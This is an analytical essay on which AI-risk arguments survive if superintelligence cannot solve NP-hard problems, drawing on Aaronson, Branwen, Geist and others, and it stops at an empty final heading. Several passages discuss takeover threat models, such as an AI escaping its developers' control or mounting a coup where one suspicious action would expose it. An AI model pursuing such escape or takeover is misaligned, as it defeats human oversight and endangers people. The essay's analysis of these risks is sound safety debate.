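# Which AI risk arguments survive if superintelligence cannot solve NP-hard problems

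## What complexity theory rules out

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory and other resources it takes to solve a problem. It differs from computability theory, an older subject that studies whether a machine can solve a problem at all. Since the early 1970s, complexity theorists have identified thousands of problems, including everyday ones such as planning a delivery route, for which nobody knows a fast general method and most experts think none exists.

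Much of the debate about AI risk concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI system, or group of systems, far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. One fear is a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. A related dispute is about the speed of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Arguments on both topics depend on claims about what a sufficiently intelligent machine could work out. But if no fast method for a problem exists, no amount of intelligence will discover one. This limits some of those claims, though it takes some care to say where the limits are.

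### How running time grows

Complexity theorists describe a method by how its number of steps grows with the size of the input, which they write as n. Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares multiplying with factoring. School multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about $n^2$ steps, so doubling their length quadruples the number of steps. The fastest known way for an ordinary computer to factor an n-digit number into primes takes about $2^{n^{1/3}}$ steps, which grows far faster. A method runs in "polynomial time" if its number of steps stays below a fixed power of n, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. A problem counts as tractable if some polynomial-time method solves it, and as intractable otherwise.

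The largest supercomputers perform about $10^{18}$ steps a second. At that speed, for an input of size 100, a method that needs $100^3$ steps finishes in a trillionth of a second, while one that needs $2^{100}$ steps takes about 40,000 years. A machine a thousand times faster could handle inputs ten times larger with the cubic method, but with the exponential method it could only go from size 100 to size 110 in the same 40,000 years. Adding parallel processors also helps the exponential method very little. Aaronson, in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, calls even $10^{20}$ processors "peanuts" against logic problems with hundreds of thousands of variables. If the method is to try every combination, that many processors can handle only about 66 more variables than one processor in the same time.

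### P, NP and the hardest problems in NP

Two examples recur throughout complexity theory. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits each city on a list once, given the distances between them. Thirty cities allow about $4.4 \times 10^{30}$ tours, so checking them one by one on the machine above would take about 140,000 years. Boolean satisfiability asks whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. In the version called 3-SAT, the formula is a set of clauses that must all hold, each with at most three variables. A small formula with no solution combines four conditions: at least one of x, y and z is true, at least one is false, x equals y, and y equals z.

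P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class for which every "yes" has a witness, an example that proves the answer and that a computer can check in polynomial time. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial".) Satisfiability is in NP because a setting of the variables that satisfies the formula is a witness, which a computer can check by substituting the values. The travelling salesman problem is in NP when phrased as "is there a tour shorter than k?", because a computer can check a proposed tour by adding up its length. Everything in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the reverse is true.

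A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is NP-complete. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved that such problems exist by showing that 3-SAT is one. The proof uses the fact that every problem in NP has a program that checks witnesses. This program can be written as a circuit of logic gates whose unknown inputs are the witness. Each gate gets its own variable, short clauses force each variable to match its gate's output, and one more clause requires the last gate to output "yes". The resulting formula can be satisfied exactly when the original problem has a witness. In 1972 Richard Karp used similar translations to show that the travelling salesman problem and many others are also NP-complete. Aaronson (2017) concludes in *P ?= NP*, a long survey, that for the question of whether P equals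 NP, all these problems are re-encodings of one another.

Some problems are undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Alan Turing's example was the problem of telling whether any given program will ever stop, and Rice's theorem extends the result to nearly every question about what programs do. An undecidable problem often becomes an intractable one when a limit is set on the size of the answer. For example, no algorithm can sort all mathematical statements into provable and unprovable, but a computer could in principle search for proofs of up to 1,000 symbols by trying all $2^{1000}$ strings. Aaronson remarks that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the search finishes. For a machine with finite time, the practical obstacle is usually intractability.

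### What the theorems leave open

NP-hardness concerns how the work grows with the size of a problem, so it implies nothing about any one size. A method that takes $1.0000001^n$ steps is exponential but still beats one that takes $n^{1000}$ at any size that comes up in practice. Better methods can also make much larger problems solvable, even though the work still grows exponentially. A method that builds up the best routes through small groups of cities solves the travelling salesman problem in about $2^n$ steps times a modest polynomial, which cuts the 30-city case from 140,000 years to around a millionth of a second. For 3-SAT, Uwe Schöning found a randomised method in 1999 that takes about $(4/3)^n$ steps, which raises the number of variables that would take 40,000 years from 100 to about 240. Aaronson concedes that the line between polynomial and exponential is a convention, but defends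 it on experience. Most of the tractable problems people care about have methods that run in $n$, $n^2$ or $n^3$ steps, and for most of the rest, the only known methods are plainly exponential.

NP-hardness is also a statement about the worst inputs. A method may fail on some formulas and still solve nearly all the ones that come up in practice. Heuristics, which often work well but carry no guarantee, rely on this difference. How much it helps them varies strangely from case to case. Random 3-SAT formulas are hardest when there are about 4.27 clauses per variable, yet a heuristic called survey propagation solves them quickly even very close to that point. But it fails badly on random formulas with four variables per clause instead of three.

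If ordinary encryption works, some problems are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst case. Aaronson makes this point in reply to people who sometimes conclude that the theory is empty because good enough answers are nearly always available in practice. A cipher is worthless if only its rarest messages are hard to read, so cryptographers need one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse on almost any input. Having such a function is equivalent to being able to generate hard 3-SAT formulas efficiently while secretly knowing a solution to each. The reply is a good one, but it doesn't show that typical delivery-routing problems are hard, because nobody has chosen those to defeat solvers, as cryptographers do with theirs. Typical-case hardness is also an extra assumption, since nobody has derived it from P ≠ NP.

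Aaronson adds that experience makes our heuristics look better than they are, because people don't attempt searches that look hopeless. His 2017 example was a brute-force search for a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, among all proofs up to a billion lines long. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that on 20 November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude. The brute-force search is still hopeless, but this statement had a proof that mathematical insight could reach, and no theorem about proof search in general had ruled that out.

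For some problems, even finding a solution close to the best one is NP-hard. In 3-SAT with exactly three different variables in every clause, setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, because a clause fails in only one of its eight possible settings. A slightly more careful method guarantees that share. In 1997 Johan Håstad showed that guaranteeing any fixed share above 7/8 is as hard as solving NP-complete problems exactly, even on formulas where a perfect solution exists. His result is a strong form of the PCP theorem, which makes good approximation NP-hard for many other problems too. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that this makes even a slight improvement on a standard approximation technique NP-hard for a whole range of optimisation problems.

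These results also concern worst cases, so they leave open the possibility of better approximations on other instances. Whether an approximate solution is good enough depends on the task. A delivery firm can use a route slightly longer than the best one, but a setting that satisfies only 7/8 of the clauses describing a secret key is useless to someone trying to find the key.

### The hardness assumption

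When judging arguments about AI, it is worth granting a limit stronger than P ≠ NP. This limit, called the hardness assumption here, is that no physically possible machine, including a quantum computer, can solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time in general, and that some kinds of typical instance are also intractable. P ≠ NP alone concerns only worst cases on ordinary digital computers.

Quantum computers are the most serious candidate for a physical device that could solve NP-complete problems efficiently, since they can factor numbers in polynomial time. But the factoring method relies on special features that NP-complete problems do not seem to share. For a search that ignores a problem's structure, Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in the 1990s that a quantum computer can at best reduce the number of steps from about $2^n$ to about $2^{n/2}$. This doubles the feasible problem size,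 but the number of steps still grows exponentially. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, describes a newer result that rules out a class of large quantum speedups on random inputs.

Other proposals rely on natural processes to do the computing. Folklore holds that soap film stretched between pegs forms the shortest network connecting them, which is an NP-hard problem to solve. Aaronson tested this with glass plates, copper rods and liquid soap. With three or four pegs the film usually formed the shortest network, but with more it often formed a longer one, and dipping the same pegs twice could give different results. Proteins do fold quickly into low-energy shapes, probably because evolution has selected the ones that do, but there would be no reason to expect the same of a protein engineered to encode a hard 3-SAT formula. Aaronson suggests treating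 the hardness of NP-complete problems much as physicists treat the impossibility of signalling faster than light, as a constraint on new theories that experiment could still overturn.

Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, though no one has proved it. In a 2012 poll by William Gasarch, 126 respondents said that P ≠ NP and 9 that P = NP. The argument Aaronson finds strongest is that researchers have shown thousands of problems to be NP-complete and thousands of others to be in P, but have never found one in both groups, which would prove P = NP. This holds even for problems that are nearly the same. Given a satisfiable 3SAT formula, a polynomial-time algorithm can satisfy 7/8 of the clauses, but satisfying any larger fixed fraction is NP-hard.

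Assuming that superintelligence cannot solve NP-hard problems is also useful regardless of how likely this is, because it is about the strongest limit that computation theory could offer those who doubt the dangers of superintelligence. A risk argument that survives this assumption will survive any weaker limit. Concluding that an argument fails requires more caution, because the argument might still hold if the assumption is false.

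### Where the assumption stands in December 2026

P versus NP is still open. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two conjectures about other problems with an algorithm that Claude discovered. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps, and the conjecture was that no method could lower the exponent; the new one takes $n^{1.9992}$. For all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points of a network, the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995. With a billion numbers, the 3SUM saving is less than 2 per cent, before counting the method's fixed overheads, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. Both problems were already known to be in P, so slightly lowering their exponents has no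 bearing on NP-hard problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also note that their technique does not speed up satisfiability.

A result about an NP-complete problem itself followed three weeks later. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any method for 3-SAT must take at least $c^n$ steps, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed number greater than 1. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough n it takes fewer steps than any such $c^n$. OpenAI independently announced a similar result. This undercuts arguments that assumed 3-SAT requires exponential time. However, the method falls short of polynomial time, which would have settled P versus NP, and it changes nothing in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method amounts to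 exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number far larger than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe.

New results in November pointed back towards P ≠ NP. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about formulas built from addition and multiplication, which researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the main problem. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97 to 95 per cent after the October refutation and is now back to 96. The next day OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent for multiplying matrices is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) says he had never expected a lower bound of that kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, and he now thinks a proof of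 P ≠ NP may not be far off.

The typical-case half of the assumption is less certain. Basu and Sabin note that AI has not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption, but they also quote Aaronson as "virtually certain" that AI companies are holding back major cryptographic results. In early December the news aggregator behind AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* page carried reports that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. The public-key systems that protect internet traffic depend on highly structured mathematical problems, such as factoring. None of these is known to be NP-complete, so any of them could turn out to be efficiently solvable even if P ≠ NP. One-way functions don't need such structure, so they could still exist even if all of those systems were broken.

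## The view that hard problems make superintelligence far less dangerous

Some critics of AI risk arguments think the limits of computation make superintelligence much less dangerous than its name suggests. They argue that if the problems that matter are intractable, a far smarter machine will get stuck in nearly the same places as people. Keith Adams (2026) states this view directly in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. Adams first met the AI risk community in 2013, while starting Facebook's AI research lab. His essay appears on the website of Pebblebed, a venture capital firm. Technology investors have a stake in this question, so the essay is better read as a statement of the view than as evidence for it.

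### Hard problems on every side

Adams first argues that computer science has no definition of intelligence from which anyone could prove a theorem or derive a bound, so even eminent people who discuss "artificial superintelligence" are relying on intuition. Hardness does have such a definition, and it covers every possible method of solving a problem on any machine that works like the computers we know how to design.

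Adams complains that people arguing about AI takeover usually assume the machine has godlike power over information, and question only whether it could act on the physical world, for instance by seizing the power grid or coercing a graduate student into mixing chemicals. He rejects that assumption, noting that early programmers kept running into intractable problems in ordinary tasks, such as planning a route or choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold (the knapsack problem). He concludes that our computational goals are "boxed in on all sides by hard problems", and that an AI's would be too. He would also like engineers to use such problems deliberately to contain AI, as cryptographers use them against attackers.

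An unnamed commenter applies the same idea to particular scenarios in the discussion of *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, a forum post about introducing newcomers to the risks of AI and engineered diseases. The commenter thinks much talk of AI risk treats the AI as an "NP oracle", an imaginary device that instantly answers any question in NP. One example is an AI built to design tractors that escapes its developers' control and threatens humanity. To do that, it would need a highly accurate predictive model, and computing with the model would almost certainly involve NP-complete problems. The commenter concludes that no risk scenario can require solving NP problems "of more than modest size", and that this rules out many of the scenarios people worry about.

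The first part of that conclusion is nearly right. Under the hardness assumption, a plan fails if it depends on solving large, truly hard instances of an NP-complete problem, though not all large instances are hard. The claim that many scenarios depend on hard instances rests on a mistake. The commenter supports it by saying that many interesting problems can be translated into NP-complete ones, but so can every problem in NP, including the easy ones. For example, a computer can turn the question "is this number the product of those two?" into a 3-SAT formula, even though multiplication is easy. Showing that a task is NP-hard requires translating in the other direction, by encoding arbitrary 3-SAT formulas as instances of the task. Neither Adams nor the commenter does this for any step of a takeover.

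### Diminishing returns to intelligence

Hard problems make superintelligence less dangerous only if extra intelligence doesn't help much with them. The forum commenter argues for this from the knapsack problem, where doubling the computing power lets a machine handle just one more item. In general, if a method takes $c^n$ steps on a problem of size n, then a machine k times as powerful can reach the size n′ for which $c^{n'} = k \, c^n$, so

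$$n' = n + \frac{\log k}{\log c}.$$

A method that tries every combination of items takes twice as long with each added item, so a trillion times as much computing power lets it handle only about 40 more items. The commenter asks why anyone should assume that intelligence scales like an easy problem rather than like this one.

Edward Geist, a historian who was then a nuclear security fellow at Stanford, reached a similar conclusion from the history of AI. He reviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* (Geist, 2015). Bostrom had argued that a machine of roughly human ability might improve itself and become overwhelmingly powerful within days or even minutes. Geist replied that AI researchers had already tested the assumptions behind this idea and found them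 inadequate.

His first example is the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s. It repeatedly reduced the difference between the current state and the goal. It could solve logic puzzles and prove theorems in geometry, but it was bad at practical problems, mostly because nobody could specify them fully. Researchers decided that a program's power came more from its knowledge than from its method of inference, and in the 1970s they began building programs with more knowledge. By the end of the 1980s, mathematical analyses had shown that answering a simple query could take exponential time even in very basic languages for representing knowledge. Geist quotes the computer scientist Peter Norvig: "No amount of knowledge can solve an intractable problem in the worst case." He infers that a machine might know far more than people do but would take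 longer and longer to use what it knew.

Norvig's last four words matter because the theorems are about the worst queries, while Geist's conclusion is about how real machines would perform, which depends on the queries they actually face. Some of Geist's evidence is also out of date. In 2015 he could write that neural networks had yet to show the kind of reasoning found in EURISKO, a program that won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982 by exploiting the rules. Neural networks now prove major theorems. He also cites Simon and Newell's forecast that by 1967 a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Both have since happened, but decades late. The missed date is a good reason to distrust confident timetables, but a weaker reason to expect a limit on how capable machines can become.

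Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, applies the same kind of premise to jobs. In *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*, on Scientific American's former blog network, he recalls that "computer" was once a job title. Machines have since become a billion times more capable, yet NASA's programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists far outnumber the human computers it employed in the 1960s. Myhrvold argues that this is because each advance made a new class of problems solvable, but only with human help. Since some problems will always be hard for computers, he expects people who extend the range of solvable problems to have work, "at least for now".

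But a problem that is intractable for every computer gives people no advantage unless they are better at finding ways around it, and complexity theory doesn't imply that they are. In October 2026, Claude discovered the faster algorithm for 3SUM, which is the kind of work Myhrvold had reserved for people. The AI Economy's *Microsoft’s First CTO Says AI Is ‘Three to Five Miracles’ Away* (2025) covers his later opinion that human-level AI still needs several breakthroughs. If so, superintelligence would take longer to arrive, but it would not necessarily be less dangerous.

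The forum commenter also uses weather forecasting to argue that better reasoning improves results only slightly. If a human forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, a superhuman one might give 70.234 per cent. Weather is chaotic, and by the commenter's estimate we have only about one measurement a day for each patch of atmosphere 40 kilometres across. Missing data does limit prediction, but it would do so even if P equalled NP. We also can't infer much from this example about tasks where the data already exist but people have not yet understood them.

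### What standard of proof to demand

Much of Adams's essay is about the burden of proof. Some people who fear superintelligence want governments to nationalise the AI industry, ban whole branches of computing research or fund an open-ended search for safety methods. Adams thinks they should first produce a "load-bearing formalism" at least as rigorous as complexity theory. He dismisses "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, as "a type error, not a number". He does not claim to have a formal theory of AI safety himself.

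Governments prepare for nuclear war and pandemics without a theorem that proves the danger of either, though people can reasonably want better evidence for more drastic measures. Adams's own position also lacks such a proof, since his claim that hard problems occur often enough in natural settings to hold AIs back is an informal judgement. If neither side can offer a theorem, the lack of one is no reason to think the risk is low, and people would have to judge it on the same sort of evidence they use for other dangers.

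### The argument in eight steps

None of these writers sets out a complete argument from complexity theory to low risk, but a critic, the essayist Gwern Branwen, reconstructs one in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The reconstruction draws on Myhrvold's article and on posts by the writer Ramez Naam, who modelled how diminishing returns would slow an AI's self-improvement. The table paraphrases its eight steps and adds what kind of claim each one is.

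| Step | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult. | About the world |
| 2 | Such tasks can be solved only at small sizes. | Mathematics, given the hardness assumption, but only for exact solutions in the worst case |
| 3 | The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger problems than others do. | Mathematics if all agents use the same exponential method, otherwise about the world |
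| 4 | Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward. | About the world |
| 5 | Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences. | About the world |
| 6 | An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have only small long-term consequences. | Inference from steps 1 to 5 |
| 7 | If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together have small consequences. | About the world |
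| 8 | AI will therefore have only small total consequences. | Inference from steps 6 and 7 |

Branwen's examples for step 1 include the travelling salesman problem, 3-SAT, training neural networks, proving theorems and playing Go. Mathematicians can classify each of these once it is stated as a general problem with inputs of any size. But no theorem could show that most of what an agent does consists of such problems, and none of these writers offers a count. Go is also an awkward example for the argument because, as Branwen points out, Myhrvold names chess and Go as AI's most impressive successes, and both games are computationally hard in the relevant sense.

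Branwen's wording of step 2 covers any task in NP. That is too broad, because NP also contains every yes-or-no question in P, so the step has to mean NP-hard tasks. Even then it depends on P ≠ NP, which is unproved, as Adams concedes. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* predicts that neither people nor machines will prove it in its author's lifetime. The prediction is based partly on the gulf between the problems AI had solved and the Millennium Prize problems, but AI has now proved one of those, the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who grants the hardness assumption can set this uncertainty aside.

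The knapsack formula is the best support for step 3, but only while c stays the same. A better method makes c smaller. Schöning's method for 3-SAT, for example, more than doubled the feasible number of variables. Defending step 3 in general requires arguing that a superintelligence won't find many improvements of that size, and the hardness assumption doesn't imply this.

Complexity theory doesn't cover rewards or consequences, so it can't support steps 4, 5 and 7. The weather example is some evidence for step 4, but it comes from only one field. The forum commenter also says that algorithms that are "pretty good most of the time" are useful tools and not a threat to humanity's survival, but this restates step 4 without giving a reason for it. Branwen calls the whole argument valid but rejects it, saying that each of the first five premises is questionable or false. Step 7 also needs a defence,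 because a million small effects can add up to a large one.

That leaves five steps (1, 3, 4, 5 and 7) that depend at least partly on facts about the world. Someone who gave each step an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give the argument about a one-in-three chance of working. Even if the argument fails, superintelligence could still turn out to be safe for some other reason.

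### Little risk or no omnipotence

The eight steps lead to the strong conclusion that superintelligence poses little risk. The hardness assumption alone implies the weaker conclusion that no machine will be omnipotent. The forum commenter quotes a passage by Aaronson that illustrates this second point. If a machine could solve NP-complete problems efficiently, it could find the smallest circuit that outputs, for example, a table of past stock prices. That circuit would have to capture whatever patterns the prices contain, and someone who knew the patterns could often predict later prices. Aaronson writes that with this ability in every field "we would be almost like gods", but under the hardness assumption nobody will ever have it.

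Bostrom accepts a limit of this sort. He says that no physical machine could do enough computation to be a perfect reasoner, one that always draws the best possible conclusions from its evidence. Geist objects that Bostrom then describes superintelligences that come uncomfortably close to this ideal, such as one that deduces much about the world from a few elementary facts. The objection is fair, because calling a machine superintelligent is not a reason to think it could feasibly do the computation that near-perfect inference requires.

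The AI researcher Toby Walsh draws a modest conclusion from computational complexity. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh 2016) gives six arguments against runaway self-improvement, and the last is that "even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity". Suppose a computer doubles in speed every year and plans routes by checking every possible tour. At 30 cities, it takes about five years of speedups to handle one more city in the same running time, and at 100 cities it takes nearly seven. Walsh admits that much of complexity theory is about the worst case and that AI often gets around it with heuristics, but he still expects some classes of problem to defeat even a superhuman intelligence that accepts approximate answers. Yet in the same article he predicts superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, with large effects on work and war.

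Geist doesn't infer that AI is safe either. He thinks the obstacles he describes will probably prevent the sudden appearance of an unstoppable superintelligence but won't prevent human-level AI. He warns that AI could threaten human survival without being smarter than people, by making existing weapons faster, cheaper and deadlier. He also expects AIs' goals to drift as they invent new concepts, which would defeat Bostrom's plan of giving them human-friendly goals from the start. AI's lack of omnipotence makes a takeover unlikely only if a takeover requires near-omnipotence, and none of these writers shows that it does.

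## The view that an AI need only outdo people

In his 2017 survey of the P versus NP question, Aaronson writes that robots would "merely need to be smarter than us" to defeat humanity. They could be far from omnipotent, as long as their imperfect heuristics beat the imperfect ones evolution gave us. P ≠ NP would limit every ordinary digital computer, and plausibly human brains too, so it doesn't show how people and machines compare. He adds that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one.

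This view supports fears of a takeover only if people's heuristics leave a lot of room for improvement and better heuristics would be enough to win. There is good evidence of room for improvement, but it is much harder to show that a machine with better heuristics would defeat humanity.

### Winning at Go without solving it

*Analysing KataGo* (2024) defines solving a game as finding a strategy that guarantees the best possible result however the opponent plays. In 1983 J. M. Robson proved, without assuming P ≠ NP, that no polynomial-time method can solve Go on boards of every size under Japanese rules. His theorem concerns ever larger boards, whereas people play on a fixed board of 361 points (19 by 19), but that board has about $10^{172}$ possible states, far too many to search. By 2009 researchers had solved boards of up to 30 points.

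Programs beat the best human Go players anyway. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, mention one that won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo, the strongest program they could obtain, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from each position, and a search then explores the most promising lines. This method is a heuristic in the strict sense, since nothing guarantees that it chooses the best move.

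The argument works because people are also far from perfect. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen cites an analysis in which professional Go players gave away about 1.2 per cent of their chance of winning with every move. Even top chess grandmasters rarely choose the move that a strong engine recommends more than 55 per cent of the time. A program can therefore play much better than people and still be far from perfect.

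Programming contests test Aaronson's remark more directly than Go, which few real tasks resemble. The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan invite twelve of the world's best competitive programmers each year. According to Ars Technica's *Exhausted man defeats AI model in world coding championship* (2025), the heuristic division sets NP-hard optimisation problems, on which contestants can only keep improving their scores. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model, which had led for most of the ten-hour contest.

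A year later the organisers chose a heuristic problem that they thought would favour people, and OpenAI's system won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). In the algorithm division, where contestants must compute exact answers efficiently, the system scored 8,300 points and the best human 4,300 (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). In a separate heuristic contest, an agent from Sakana AI used about $1,300 worth of computing to finish ahead of 804 human participants.

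NP-hardness limited everyone in these contests, but their results still differed. The human contestants also ran their programs on computers, so the AI's lead came from designing better heuristics.

### Branwen's replies to the eight steps

The argument from complexity to low risk began with the claim that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard (step 1). Branwen replies that the hardness proofs are about solving every possible input exactly, which an agent seldom needs to do. Programs have found the shortest tour through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest. One planning program took 14.5 seconds to satisfy a formula with almost 20 million variables. Schöning's method has a running-time guarantee that covers every 3-SAT formula, but the guarantee would be useless at that size.

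An agent can also change the task. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor so that it can always read its location from them. Branwen quotes a maxim attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones.

These replies badly weaken step 1, but they don't show that AI would have an advantage, because people wrote those route planners and satisfiability solvers and can keep using them. Any advantage has to come from using such tools better or inventing better ones.

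Step 3 claims that the best agent solves only slightly larger problems than others. Branwen replies that complexity classes leave out constant factors. Careful programming and specialised chips can make a method thousands of times faster, and a powerful agent can acquire more computers. Branwen thinks this could let it handle inputs several times larger. That is right for agents that use polynomial-time methods or fast heuristics, but not for problems where nothing better than exhaustive search exists.

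Step 4, that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards, is true of some tasks but false as a general rule. Branwen points out that in a contest the reward depends on who comes first. A sprinter can win by a hundredth of a second. A shipping company that removed the last 1 or 2 per cent of waste from its routes would have a major advantage over its rivals, because profit margins in the industry are only a few per cent. Where nobody is competing, as with a slightly better rain forecast, a small improvement may bring only a small reward.

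Branwen's biological example is more ambitious. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and the returns to extra neurons probably diminished throughout that range, yet humans, unlike cats, remade the planet. So diminishing returns don't rule out enormous consequences. But the comparison doesn't show how to estimate the effects of a further increase in intelligence, and much of human power comes from large societies and accumulated knowledge.

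### How small advantages add up

Step 5 holds that slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences. Branwen replies that advantages compound, and illustrates this with chess. Players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. A player rated $R_A$ who meets one rated $R_B$ has an expected score per game of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

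Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player ever, peaked at a rating of 2882. In 2016 the engine Komodo was rated about 3358, 476 points higher. Its expected score against him would be $1/(1 + 10^{-1.19})$, or about 0.94. If Komodo won each game with that probability, independently of the others, its chance of failing to win at least three games out of five would be about one in 500, compared with one in 16 for a single game.

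This calculation treats the expected score as a probability of winning, but a draw counts as half a point. A score of 0.94 could mean 88 per cent wins, 12 per cent draws and no losses. Branwen's figure of 94 per cent would then overstate how many games Komodo wins, while the figure for the five-game match would be slightly too low. Komodo would fail to win the match only if all five games were draws, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches.

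Much smaller advantages also add up over enough contests. With no draws, a player who wins 55 per cent of games wins a five-game match 59 per cent of the time, a 101-game match 84 per cent of the time and a 1,001-game match 99.9 per cent of the time. This only works if a player can lose a game and carry on. When every step has to succeed, adding steps makes failure more likely. A plan with twenty essential steps, each with a 94 per cent chance of success, works only 29 per cent of the time. A small advantage therefore helps an AI that competes with people over many years in business or research more than one that attempts a coup in which a single failure would expose it.

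Branwen disputes step 7, the claim that AIs with small individual effects have small effects together, because people can copy software. Even minds no better than ours could transform society if there were billions of them.

### Superhuman but not omnipotent

Branwen debated the essay on Reddit in 2016 with lazygraduatestudent, a user who studies complexity theory and thought Branwen was too dismissive of hardness. The user argued that many naturally occurring problems, such as scheduling an airline's flights, proving theorems and finding bugs in code, are hard in practice as well as in theory. Some of these may be harder than breaking ciphers, because a cipher has to be based on a problem that is easy for anyone who holds the key.

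The theorist nevertheless accepted that AI could kill everyone. An AI doesn't have to work out who wins from a randomly chosen Go position to beat people consistently, and that task might be too hard even for a quantum computer built from the whole galaxy. The theorist said that if a task is hard, people can't do it either. Branwen called this a "cute reversal" and objected that it doesn't rule out people and AIs being equally stuck. That objection is correct, so the argument also needs the results in Go and at AtCoder, which show that two agents can both fall far short of perfection while one is much better than the other.

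The two also disagreed about how much control can replace prediction. Branwen applied von Neumann's maxim to chaotic systems and added that if AIs couldn't control such a system, people could hardly use it against them. The theorist replied that Go is intractable without being unstable, so control doesn't get around the difficulty. The theorist also gave the example of a well-designed cipher, which a superintelligence might never break. Branwen answered that attackers usually bypass ciphers rather than break them.

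The theorist and Branwen disagreed most sharply over whether to think of a superintelligence as a very fast human or as something closer to a god. The theorist preferred the fast human, because a person with pencil and paper can carry out any procedure, given enough time. Branwen said that understanding an AI a million times too slowly would be little help in controlling it. The theorist granted this but still thought the fast human a better guide to what an AI could do. Branwen then questioned whether speed was the only difference, asking if a human is just a very fast chimpanzee.

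Another participant asked why omnipotence mattered at all. It matters to scenarios in which an AI does something close to impossible, such as perfectly predicting how the world will respond to its political moves. The theorist's argument counts against those scenarios but does little against ones in which the AI is simply better than its opponents.

A 2023 forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, goes further than Branwen and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human abilities. Like Branwen, its author says that an agent can often accept an approximation or avoid a hard problem altogether. For instance, people who say that a superintelligence couldn't build nanotechnology usually point to an abstract modelling task that is provably hard in full generality, and assume that the builder would have to solve it. The author had never seen anyone show convincingly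 that the practical task requires solving the general one.

One commenter objected that approximations introduce errors, which accumulate over a long plan. When many people decide independently, the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially, so a planner can only assign probabilities to them. One action that arouses suspicion could get the AI shut down. The author answered in general terms that an AI could learn from trial and error with far fewer attempts than people need. In support, the author noted that engineers have designed computer processors, although someone who didn't know this might have guessed that it would take an intractable amount of trial and error.

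The commenter's point about errors is good, but it is mostly about uncertainty, not NP-hardness. It would apply even if P equalled NP, because a planner would still lack information about what each person knows and wants. The post's claim is still too strong, because its author expects some ciphers to resist even a superintelligence, which is a practical limit.

*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* takes the opposite side, with examples such as seating wedding guests and timetabling exams. In the comments, though, its author mostly agreed with Branwen and described complexity as a "soft limit" in some circumstances. That position is more defensible than either extreme, since how much the limit matters depends on the task.

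### How large an advantage is enough

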